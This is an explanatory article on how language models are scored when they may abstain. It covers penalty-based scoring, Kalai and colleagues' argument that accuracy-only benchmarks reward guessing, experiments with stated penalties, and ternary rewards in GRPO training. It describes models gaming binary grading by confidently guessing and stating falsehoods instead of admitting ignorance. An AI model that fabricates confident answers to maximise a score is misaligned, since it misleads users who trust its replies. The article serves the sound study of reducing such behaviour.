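# Scoring rules that reward guessing and reinforcement learning that rewards abstention

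## What is counted when a language model may decline to answer

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and that writes replies to what a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. There are factual questions a model can't answer, and the usual example is the birthday of someone who is not famous. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

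When a language model may decline to answer a question, its reply can be right, wrong or an abstention. A model abstains when it gives no specific answer, for instance by writing "I don't know". A blind guess is sometimes right, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) puts the odds of guessing a birthday correctly at 1 in 365. Researchers call a plausible falsehood, confidently stated, a hallucination. In question-answering tests, that means a wrong answer where the model could have abstained.

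In SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, a second language model compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the marks with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect, because hedging does not excuse a contradiction. A reply that tells the user to look it up counts as not attempted. The researchers read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two.

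This sorting is clean only for short questions with one answer each. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing abstention, uses a looser definition that includes caveats, partial answers and remarks on what is wrong with the question. Its grader, a small model, matched human labels 88% of the time. Models also decline requests for safety or policy reasons. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) treats these refusals together with abstention due to lack of knowledge, but the counts below exclude them.

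### Questions the model cannot answer and questions nobody can

A model can lack an answer for two reasons. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "model uncertainty" for cases where a question has a single right answer that a particular model cannot reach without outside help, and "data uncertainty" for cases where the question has no unique answer because it is ambiguous or leaves out something essential. The unlisted birthday is a case of model uncertainty, since the date exists and somebody knows it. In an example of data uncertainty from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog's owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give her. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned, so no amount of learning would let a model answer.

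Kirichenko and colleagues list six kinds of question that call for abstention:

- nobody has an agreed answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the events in question happened after the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal viewpoint;
- the supplied context lacks a key detail;
- the user's intention is unclear.

Most of these are flaws in the question, but the one about recent events would count as model uncertainty under Ren and colleagues' definition, because a search engine could find the answer.

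If a question leaves out the dog's weight, the model should ask the user for it, whereas if the model lacks a fact, it should search for it. The two cases also need different tests. Researchers can label a flawed question in advance and count an abstention as correct, but the questions a model doesn't know the answer to vary from model to model, so Ren and colleagues find them by seeing which answerable questions a model fails.

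They then gave 18 models the option of replying "Data Uncertain" or "Model Uncertain", and scored each label by F1, which combines the share of true cases the model caught with the share of its labels that were correct. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for flawed questions and 29.0 for its own gaps. The small open model Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 and 4.0, while GPT-4o's scores were closer, at 78.2 and 66.6. A low second score can reflect wrong answers, wrongly blaming the question, or both. Either way, a model that spots flawed questions well may still be poor at identifying gaps in its own knowledge. Questions of the birthday type are harder to abstain on, and most of the dispute over scoring concerns them.

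### Accuracy, coverage, risk and hallucination rate

When a model can decline to answer, a single percentage no longer describes its test result. Suppose that on the same 100 questions, Model A answers 90 and gets 45 right, while Model B answers 50 and gets 40 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 | 40 |
| Wrong | 45 | 10 |
| Abstained | 10 | 50 |
| Accuracy (right, out of all questions) | 45% | 40% |
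| Coverage (answered, out of all questions) | 90% | 50% |
| Risk (wrong, out of answered questions) | 50% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong, out of all questions) | 45% | 10% |

Model A has higher accuracy, but Model B has much lower risk, since four in five of the answers it gives are right, compared with half of A's. Coverage and risk are the standard pair of measures in the older literature on classifiers that may decline to classify, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines them in the same way. The other two measures can be calculated from them. Hallucination rate is coverage times risk (0.9 × 0.5 for A), and accuracy is coverage times the share of the answers given that are right.

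Real models differ in much the same way. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reported that its older model o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but its risk is 76%, against 54% for the newer one.

A model can easily score well on any one of these measures in an unhelpful way. It can raise its accuracy by guessing at everything, bring its hallucination rate to zero by answering nothing, or bring its risk close to zero by answering only the one or two questions it is surest of. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, attribute this to the value each measure implicitly gives an abstention. Accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, the hallucination rate counts it the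 same as a right one, and accuracy minus hallucination rate places it halfway between.

The hallucination rate is perhaps the most misleading of these, because it improves even when a model abstains at random. If model A withholds 30 of its 90 answers at random, about 30 of the remaining 60 will be right. The hallucination rate falls from 45% to about 30%, but the risk is still about 50%, because random abstention doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

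Zhang and colleagues also compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has a much lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%) but also much lower accuracy (4.95% against 72%). We can't tell from these rates which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest about. A fair comparison uses matched coverage, where both models answer the same share of questions, and then compares their risk. In the worked example, we would have to make A withhold the 40 additional answers it is least sure of before we could say that B is better at choosing which questions to answer.

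### When an answer pays

People who rank models usually still want one number. SimpleQA provides an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right, and B beats A on it, 53% to 47%. But Wei and colleagues point out a loophole, which they credit to Adam Kalai. An extra answer raises the F-score, on average, whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. To get a high F-score, a model should therefore always give an answer that is more likely right than wrong, however harmful mistakes may be where the model is used.

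Their alternative is to subtract points for errors. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points (some papers write L or p). Model A then scores 45 − 45λ and model B scores 40 − 10λ. With no penalty, A leads by 45 to 40. With λ = 1, B leads by 30 to 0. They tie at λ = 1/7, so a penalty of a seventh of a point per error cancels A's lead.

The penalty also settles when a model that wants points ought to answer. Let q be the probability that its answer is right. With probability q it gains 1, and with probability 1 − q it loses λ, so the expected score of answering is

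q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering has the higher expected score when (1 + λ)q − λ is above 0, or equivalently when q exceeds the answering threshold, λ/(1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Answering threshold | Expected score of an answer with a 60% chance of being right | Model A's total | Model B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 | 45 | 40 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 | 0 | 30 |
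| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | −90 | 10 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −360 | −50 |

The row for λ = 0 is binary grading, which most tests use. It gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Its threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday. A penalty above 1/364 of a point makes that birthday guess worse than abstaining. At λ = 9, both models would have scored higher by answering nothing and getting zero. A model's total is positive at that penalty only if more than 90% of the answers it gives are right, and Wei and colleagues noted in 2024 that none of the models they tested managed this.

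The tie at λ = 1/7 also fits the formula. Suppose A and B are the same underlying model, but A answers 40 questions that B declines. A gets 5 of them right and 35 wrong, a success rate of 12.5%, which equals the threshold at λ = 1/7. The extra guesses raise A's score only if the penalty is below 1/7.

Rearranged, the formula gives a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a chosen threshold t. Kalai and colleagues propose stating both the threshold and the penalty in the test question. Their 2025 text mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the correct figure of 3.

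These ideas predate language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input it cannot classify. Papers on abstention still call λ/(1 + λ) Chow's threshold, including *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The classification literature tends to state the rule in costs. An error costs 1, a rejection costs some smaller amount c, and the system should answer only when its best guess has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case c = 0.2, where the probability must be above 80%. The two versions of the rule are equivalent when c = 1/(1 + λ), so a rejection cost of 0.2 corresponds to λ = 4.

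Human examiners have used both forms of the rule. Some exams deduct marks for wrong answers, among them India's JEE and NEET and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Others give zero for an error and partial credit for a blank. The two schemes are equivalent. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, adding λ to each score and dividing by 1 + λ makes a right answer worth 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention λ/(1 + λ), which is the answering threshold. At λ = 1, model A's total becomes 45 plus half of its 10 abstentions, or 50, and model B's becomes 40 plus half of its 50, or 65. B's lead shrinks from 30 points to 15 because the unit has changed, but the order of any two models stays the same. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues told their models about the credit for abstaining because they thought it simpler to grasp. If a blank earns 75%, a model should guess only when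 it is more than 75% sure.

To apply Chow's rule, a system needs to know only which side of the threshold q falls on. Nobody has to choose a penalty either, because Franc and colleagues prove that fixing the highest acceptable risk or the lowest acceptable coverage leads to the same kind of policy, which ranks questions by the expected risk of answering and answers only those below a cutoff. The system still needs a usable signal of q for each question. The rule also describes an agent that maximizes its expected score, and whether training turns a language model into such an agent is an empirical question.

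### The stages of training

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, until the model predicts the next word well across a huge collection of text. The sentences in that text aren't labeled true or false. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. A model whose training text didn't include someone's birthday can still write a fluent sentence giving a date.

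Post-training is everything developers do after this to turn the text predictor into a useful assistant. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a typical sequence of fine-tuning on examples of good replies, then optimization on human feedback and, more recently, training against a reward that a program can verify. That last step is reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The model writes several answers to a question, a checker compares each final answer with the known one, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common form of this reward as its baseline, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else. "I don't know" then earns the same as a wrong answer, so the answering threshold is zero, as under binary grading. A ternary reward gives abstention its own value, usually 0, between the other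 two.

Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes anew from the input text and passes to the next layer, whereas weights stay fixed once training ends. Kalai and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that earlier researchers found signals in activations of whether an answer is accurate and how uncertain the model is. A researcher can fit a small classifier to read such a signal, use its output as an estimate of q, and withhold weak answers after the model has written them. Activation steering changes what the model writes by adding a vector to its activations as it runs.

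## The case that scoring by accuracy keeps models guessing

Developers have several ways of reducing hallucination, yet even the best models still state falsehoods with confidence. Kalai and colleagues proposed an explanation in a September 2025 preprint. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, with experiments they ran that February. Three of the four researchers have worked for OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

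"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Later training could remove many of these errors. But developers mostly judge models by accuracy, which rewards guessing, so they have a reason to keep models guessing.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues begin with the task of recognizing true statements, which looks easier than writing them. The task is to label each statement in a set as valid or invalid. Half of the statements are true and come from the training text, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random.

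Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text. If there are E possible errors, we label a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and invalid otherwise. The theorem relates how often the model errs when it writes to how often these labels are wrong:

writing error rate ≥ 2 × labelling error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. There are usually far more ways to be wrong than to be right, so V/E is small. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text.

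The factor of 2 arises in both ways a label can be wrong. In the first, the model gives a false statement a probability above 1/E, so we wrongly label it valid. That probability is more than twice the statement's share of the pile, which is only 1/(2E). In the second, the model gives a true statement too low a probability, so we wrongly label it an error. Suppose such statements make up 10% of the pile. They then make up 20% of the training text, because the text supplied only half of the pile. A model that matches the text must also put about 20% of its probability on statements below the cutoff. The true ones get at most V/E in total, since each gets at most 1/E, and the rest goes to errors.

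Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the text always answers such questions with a date. Nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the labels are no better than a coin toss and the labelling error rate is 50%. With one valid date and 364 errors, the theorem gives a writing error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, if δ is zero, which is also the error rate of a blind guess.

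δ is the gap between the share of the model's own output that falls above the probability cutoff and the share of the training text that does. The theorem would be of little use if δ could be large. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes an error, and the theorem permits this because the model's probabilities look nothing like the training text. Pretraining rules out a large δ, because if δ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would make the model better at predicting its training text, which means training is incomplete. Requiring δ to be zero is similar to requiring that a weather forecaster's average forecast chance of rain equal the share of days on which it rains.

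The theorem covers models that imitate text. Kalai and colleagues say a well-aligned model should not hallucinate, and so should be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. The theorem doesn't explain why hallucinations survive post-training.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound. They call a question a singleton if exactly one example in the training data answers it. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data are singletons, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

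The link between the two percentages comes from an estimator that Alan Turing devised. If 20% of the entries in a birdwatcher's log are species that appear in it only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species missing from the log is about 20%. Similarly, the facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how many facts the data is missing.

The proof in Kalai and colleagues' supplement relies on the fact that what a model learned can't depend on answers it never saw. We can therefore imagine drawing those answers at random after training ends, so no model could have anticipated them.

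The exact bound subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate. For N training examples and a question with 364 wrong answers, it is

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. The third term matters when N is small. If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, a million examples guarantee a hallucination rate of only about 8%, while a billion guarantee about 19%. The bound can't be raised much either. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen and guesses at the others as often as the training text answers them. Its hallucination rate is close to the singleton rate.

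"I don't know" counts as a valid reply throughout, and the training data may contain many such replies. Adding more doesn't remove the problem, because a model that imitates the text still answers questions as often as they are answered in the text.

This simplified setting assumes that answers are random and independent, that each has only one wording, and that the training data looks like an ideal dialogue with the questions users will later ask. Kalai and colleagues say that real conditions are likely to be worse. They also say that the singleton rate fails to explain why models invent references, as they are known to do. Web pages, CVs and reference lists mention books and articles many times, so few of these should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may store this kind of fact poorly.

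Another example of a poor fit is a model that predicts each word from the previous two. It can't complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" correctly, because both end in the same two words, so it must be wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on. In an empirical follow-up that Kalai and colleagues cite, Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

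### Why abstaining never wins under binary grading

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar birthdays. To explain why models still guess, Kalai and colleagues first show (Observation 1) that under binary grading, abstaining is never a test-taker's best response, whatever it believes about the answer.

The proof relies on a question having finitely many plausible replies, at least one of which is right and isn't an abstention. The test-taker's probabilities that each non-abstaining reply is right therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of these replies has a probability above zero. That reply has a positive expected score, while every abstention scores zero.

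This is the λ = 0 case of Chow's rule, but the proof holds even if the test-taker's beliefs are inaccurate or uncalibrated. It assumes that the grader gives every abstention zero, that the question has a right answer other than abstaining, and that the test-taker cares only about points. The second assumption is needed because a guess also scores zero on a question with no acceptable answer, so abstaining ties with it.

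Observation 1 also shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size. Guessing a birthday adds 1/365 of a point on average, which hardly matters on a leaderboard. On a multiple-choice test with ten options, such as MMLU-Pro, guessing blindly on 1,000 questions would add about 100 right answers. Partial knowledge raises the gain further, so the pressure to guess is strongest when a model has some idea of the answer but is probably wrong.

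### Ten benchmarks and what they give for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common binary grading is. Two combine existing tests, and the other two each report a single test that the leaderboard's makers created. Together they contain ten different benchmarks.

| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
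| HELM Capabilities | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Omni-MATH, IFEval | None |
| HELM Capabilities | WildBench | Minimal |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | BIG-Bench Hard, MATH (hardest level), MuSR, and again MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval | None |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's Last Exam | None |

WildBench, the single exception, may also encourage guessing. In it, a second language model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, replies that don't help the user in a meaningful way get a 3 or 4, while fair replies with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations get a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply containing a fabrication.

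Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, reports calibration error as well as accuracy. Calibration error compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues don't think this can stand in for a measure of hallucination, because a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

The four leaderboards were chosen for their influence, and the full HELM collection is much larger. It includes some tests where "I don't know" is the right answer, such as a bias test that asks which of two people planted a bomb without giving any evidence. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination tests also exist, but argue that a model's score on one such test matters little if nearly every prominent test rewards guessing. They therefore want to change how existing tests are scored.

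### What happens when the question states the scoring

They propose the open rubric, a question that includes the scoring for wrong answers and abstentions. They tested it on SimpleQA with two OpenAI models. In the usual closed format, GPT-5-mini is the more cautious model. In the open version, they told the models that wrong answers carried no penalty, so the models should always give their best guess.

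| | GPT-5-mini, closed | o4-mini, closed | GPT-5-mini, open (λ = 0) | o4-mini, open (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

With no rubric, o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it makes almost four times as many errors. When both models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini is 1.6 points more accurate, so its lower accuracy without a rubric was partly due to caution rather than lack of knowledge.

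The two conditions also give a rough idea of how well GPT-5-mini had chosen when to abstain. In the open version it answered another 61.7% of the questions, which raised its accuracy by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9 points. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it had given unprompted. A penalty of about a tenth of a point per error would have cancelled the gain from the extra answers.

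In their other experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scores would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucination. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it returns the first one, and if they aren't, it abstains. The researchers ran this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all of SimpleQA. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the plain model and the second is for the model with the check. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores at λ = 0 and λ = 1.

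| | Accuracy, closed | Wrong answers, closed | Accuracy, open (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% |

The check removes about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowers the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, the check raises all four models' scores at every penalty tested, from 0 to 9.

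This result is weaker than it first looks. At λ = 0, the rubric tells the model never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The gain of one or two points in the last column therefore comes from having two attempts, not from abstaining. A penalty for errors also favours the check even when the model isn't told about it. On closed questions scored at λ = 1, the check raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 per question and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.21. The open rubric mainly removes the conflict with plain accuracy, since a system that reads it can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they do.

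Like GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 could correctly answer some questions it had declined. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included a statement that wrong guesses carried no penalty. The other three models' accuracy barely changed because they were already answering more than 90% of the questions.

### Does the scoring cause the guessing?

Observation 1 describes an ideal test-taker, and a trained model need not behave like one. Nobody in these experiments compared models trained or selected under different scoring rules. The step from "guessing maximizes the score" to "models guess because of the scores" assumes that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with benchmark results in mind. This is plausible, and developers do advertise such results. Kalai and colleagues list model reports from Google and OpenAI that feature several of the ten benchmarks, but they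 don't document a case where a developer discarded a more honest model because its accuracy was lower.

Their own data contains a counterexample to the strong form of the claim. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, while the company's older o4-mini abstained on under 3%, though both faced much the same public leaderboards. So binary grading doesn't force a developer to release a model that guesses. At most it puts a model that abstains at a disadvantage, which for GPT-5-mini was 4.6 points of accuracy.

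Reinforcement learning with a binary outcome reward creates the same incentive during training. A model could learn to guess from that reward even if no leaderboard existed. Changing the benchmarks would then help only if developers changed their training rewards to match. The SimpleQA experiments test finished models, so they can't show whether the guessing came from the training reward or from pressure to score well on benchmarks.

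The other main difficulty is that users rarely say how much a mistake would matter to them, so Kalai and colleagues grant that closed questions are more realistic. An open-rubric test measures whether a model can adjust to stated stakes, and a developer could train that skill without changing how the model answers ordinary questions. Such a model would do well on the new tests and still invent birthdays for a user who gave no rubric. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed tests with scores suited to each context could measure whether a model judges the severity of an error for itself, but they note that assessing different harms is hard. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also leaves no category for a hedged answer like "I would guess 1962", which may be what the user needs.

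### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Open rubrics can work only if models act on them, and two sets of tests seem to give conflicting results on whether they do. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 models the option to say "I don't know" and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. The penalties were 1, 5, 25 and 100 points, and a control condition had none. At a penalty of 100 points (λ = 100), a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

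The models almost never took the option to abstain. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, they never abstained in roughly 70,000 replies, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, abstentions stayed near zero and the share of wrong answers hardly changed. A model that answers all of those problems and gets 96% right scores about −3 points per question at λ = 100, whereas abstaining on every question would score zero. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override what models learned in training, and use this to justify changing the training reward.

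Kalai and colleagues found that, with one exception, their four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose from 0 to 50%, 75% and then 90%.

The two studies differ most in their questions. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and in the closed condition the four models got between 28% and 47% of the answers wrong. On GSM8K the 11 models were right 85% to 96% of the time. A model that is nearly always right has fewer doubtful cases, and a worked solution to an arithmetic problem probably looks more convincing than a half-remembered date. Results on Mohamadi and colleagues' third dataset, GPQA, support this reading. Accuracy on its graduate-level science questions was only 24% to 74%, and some models did abstain more when wrong answers were penalized. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of the questions with no penalty and on 20.8% at λ = 100, and DeepSeek-Chat went from 1.6% to 10.9%. Difficulty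 can't be the whole explanation, though, because some models got a third of MedQA wrong and still never abstained.

The two studies also have no models in common. Mohamadi and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Llama 3.3, all older than the models that Kalai and colleagues ran in February 2026. Developers may have trained the newer models to follow such instructions more closely, but neither study can show this.

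The answer format may also matter. MedQA and GPQA are multiple-choice, with "I don't know" as option E after four substantive choices. SimpleQA questions are open-ended, so a model that doesn't know the answer has no plausible options to pick from. The wording of the stakes seems less important. Kalai and colleagues offered partial credit for abstaining and Mohamadi and colleagues announced a deduction for errors, but a small comparison by Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with both.

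The different baselines also make the results look further apart than they are. In Mohamadi and colleagues' control condition, models could already say "I don't know". At a threshold of zero, Kalai and colleagues' rubric includes an instruction to make a best guess, so part of the rise in abstention between thresholds of zero and 50% comes from removing that instruction. Its removal can't explain the further rise from 50% to 90%.

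Both studies found that models respond to penalties in the right direction but stop well short of the threshold. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four of Kalai and colleagues' models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Neither study settles why models keep answering when wrong answers are penalized. A model may have learned to answer regardless of the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret their results this way. Or it may follow the rule correctly but overestimate its chance of being right. It would then answer at λ = 100 if it wrongly put that chance at 99%. Kalai and colleagues describe their models' negative scores as overconfidence. The two explanations call for different remedies, since a better scoring rule does little for a model that can't tell when it is wrong.

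Mohamadi and colleagues give an example that fits the first explanation, though its answer key may be wrong. In a GSM8K question at λ = 5, Adrien earned $40,000, which was 30% more than Lylah, and his salary rose by 40% over the next four years. The task is to find their combined salary after both salaries "increased simultaneously". DeepSeek-V3 wrote that this was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply given the possible loss of 5 points, but then answered $99,076.92. The researchers count this as wrong, although it is correct if both salaries rose by 40%.

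Errors in the answer key distort scores heavily when the penalty for a wrong answer is high. If 1% of a test's reference answers are wrong, a perfect solver that answers every question scores 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01 at a penalty of λ = 100. The results at penalties of 1 and 5 are therefore more informative than the dramatic ones at 100.

### Frontier models in autumn 2026

All of these models now have successors. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, runs a current test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, that separates wrong answers from abstentions. It has 3,000 questions in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. The main measure, the net score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to λ = 1.

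The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including partial answers and abstentions. The worked example of models A and B uses a different denominator.

In mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate on the test. In late October, the firm's figure for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, was 50%. Google's models had far lower rates at high effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

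We need to convert these rates before comparing them with risk or coverage. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so two published figures for a model let us estimate the rest.

| | Net score | Right | Wrong | Wrong, out of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | about 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | about 65% | about 17% | about 21% |
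| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 24% |

If the firm ranked these models by accuracy, Claude Fable 5.1 would come first and Gemini 4 Carbon last. The net score reverses that order, as does any penalty above roughly half a point per error. Kalai and colleagues describe this effect, and it appears here in current models. The reversal doesn't show that Google's model is better at recognizing what it doesn't know, because the models weren't compared at matched coverage.

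The wide spread between companies is also hard to explain with a simple version of the theory. Their models compete on the same public benchmarks, yet the rate runs from 4% to 59%. Developers evidently have room to respond differently to whatever pressure those benchmarks create.

Rates can also change quickly within one company. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't mean that OpenAI's models got worse.

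Leaderboards have begun to change since the survey of June 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in the firm's overall ranking of models, and gives 1 minus the hallucination rate another 5%. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. It earns 6 points for accuracy and 2.5 for its hallucination rate of 50%, since half of the 40 questions it didn't get right were wrong answers. If it guesses on the 20 abstentions and gets half of them right, it earns 7 points for accuracy, but every remaining miss is now a wrong answer, so its hallucination rate is 100% and its total falls from 8.5 to 7.

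That is the incentive Kalai and colleagues want, but the formula can also penalize correct guesses. If all 20 guesses had been right, the total would still have fallen, to 8, because a model that never abstains has a hallucination rate of 100% however few mistakes it makes. The net score avoids this problem because a right answer always raises it.

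## The case for reinforcement learning that gives credit for abstention

Several research groups try to remove the incentive to guess during training by replacing the binary reward with a ternary one, in which a wrong answer loses λ points. They leave the rest of training mostly unchanged. Nobody has to label in advance which questions are too hard for the model, because its attempts during training reveal this.

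Researchers can also test the proposal directly by training the same model twice on the same questions, changing only the reward, and comparing how often it guesses.

Mohamadi and colleagues also repeated their test of stated penalties on a model whose training they controlled, Alibaba's small, open Qwen3-1.7B. Before training with penalties, it abstained on 6.6% of medical exam questions when the stated penalty for an error was 1 point, and on 5.9% when it was 5 points. After training at those two penalties, it abstained on 46% and 93%, respectively.

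### How GRPO turns rewards into credit

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each training question the model writes a group of responses, often eight. A checker gives each one a reward, and the algorithm then computes the response's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm changes the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A response therefore earns credit only for doing better than the model's other attempts at the same question.

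Suppose a model writes four responses to a question about an obscure birthday. One is "I don't know" and the other three are wrong dates.

| | Binary reward | Advantage | Ternary reward (λ = 1) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The abstention | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1.73 |
| Each wrong date | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

With the binary reward, all four responses score the same as the group mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. With the ternary reward, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The abstention is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong date is 0.25 below it, and dividing by 0.433 gives the figures in the table. (Software that divides by 3 instead of 4 when computing the standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5.)

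If one of the four responses had been right, the abstention would have scored below the mean under the binary reward, the same as the wrong dates. An abstention's advantage under a binary reward is therefore always zero or negative.

Under the ternary reward, an abstention can gain or lose credit. A group of G responses with k right answers and m wrong ones has a mean reward of (k − λm)/G. An abstention's reward is 0, so its advantage has the opposite sign to the mean, and abstaining gains credit exactly when k is less than λm. Equivalently, the share of right answers among the answers given, k/(k + m), must be below λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's threshold again, with that share in place of q, the probability of being right. At λ = 1, an abstention gains credit whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones.

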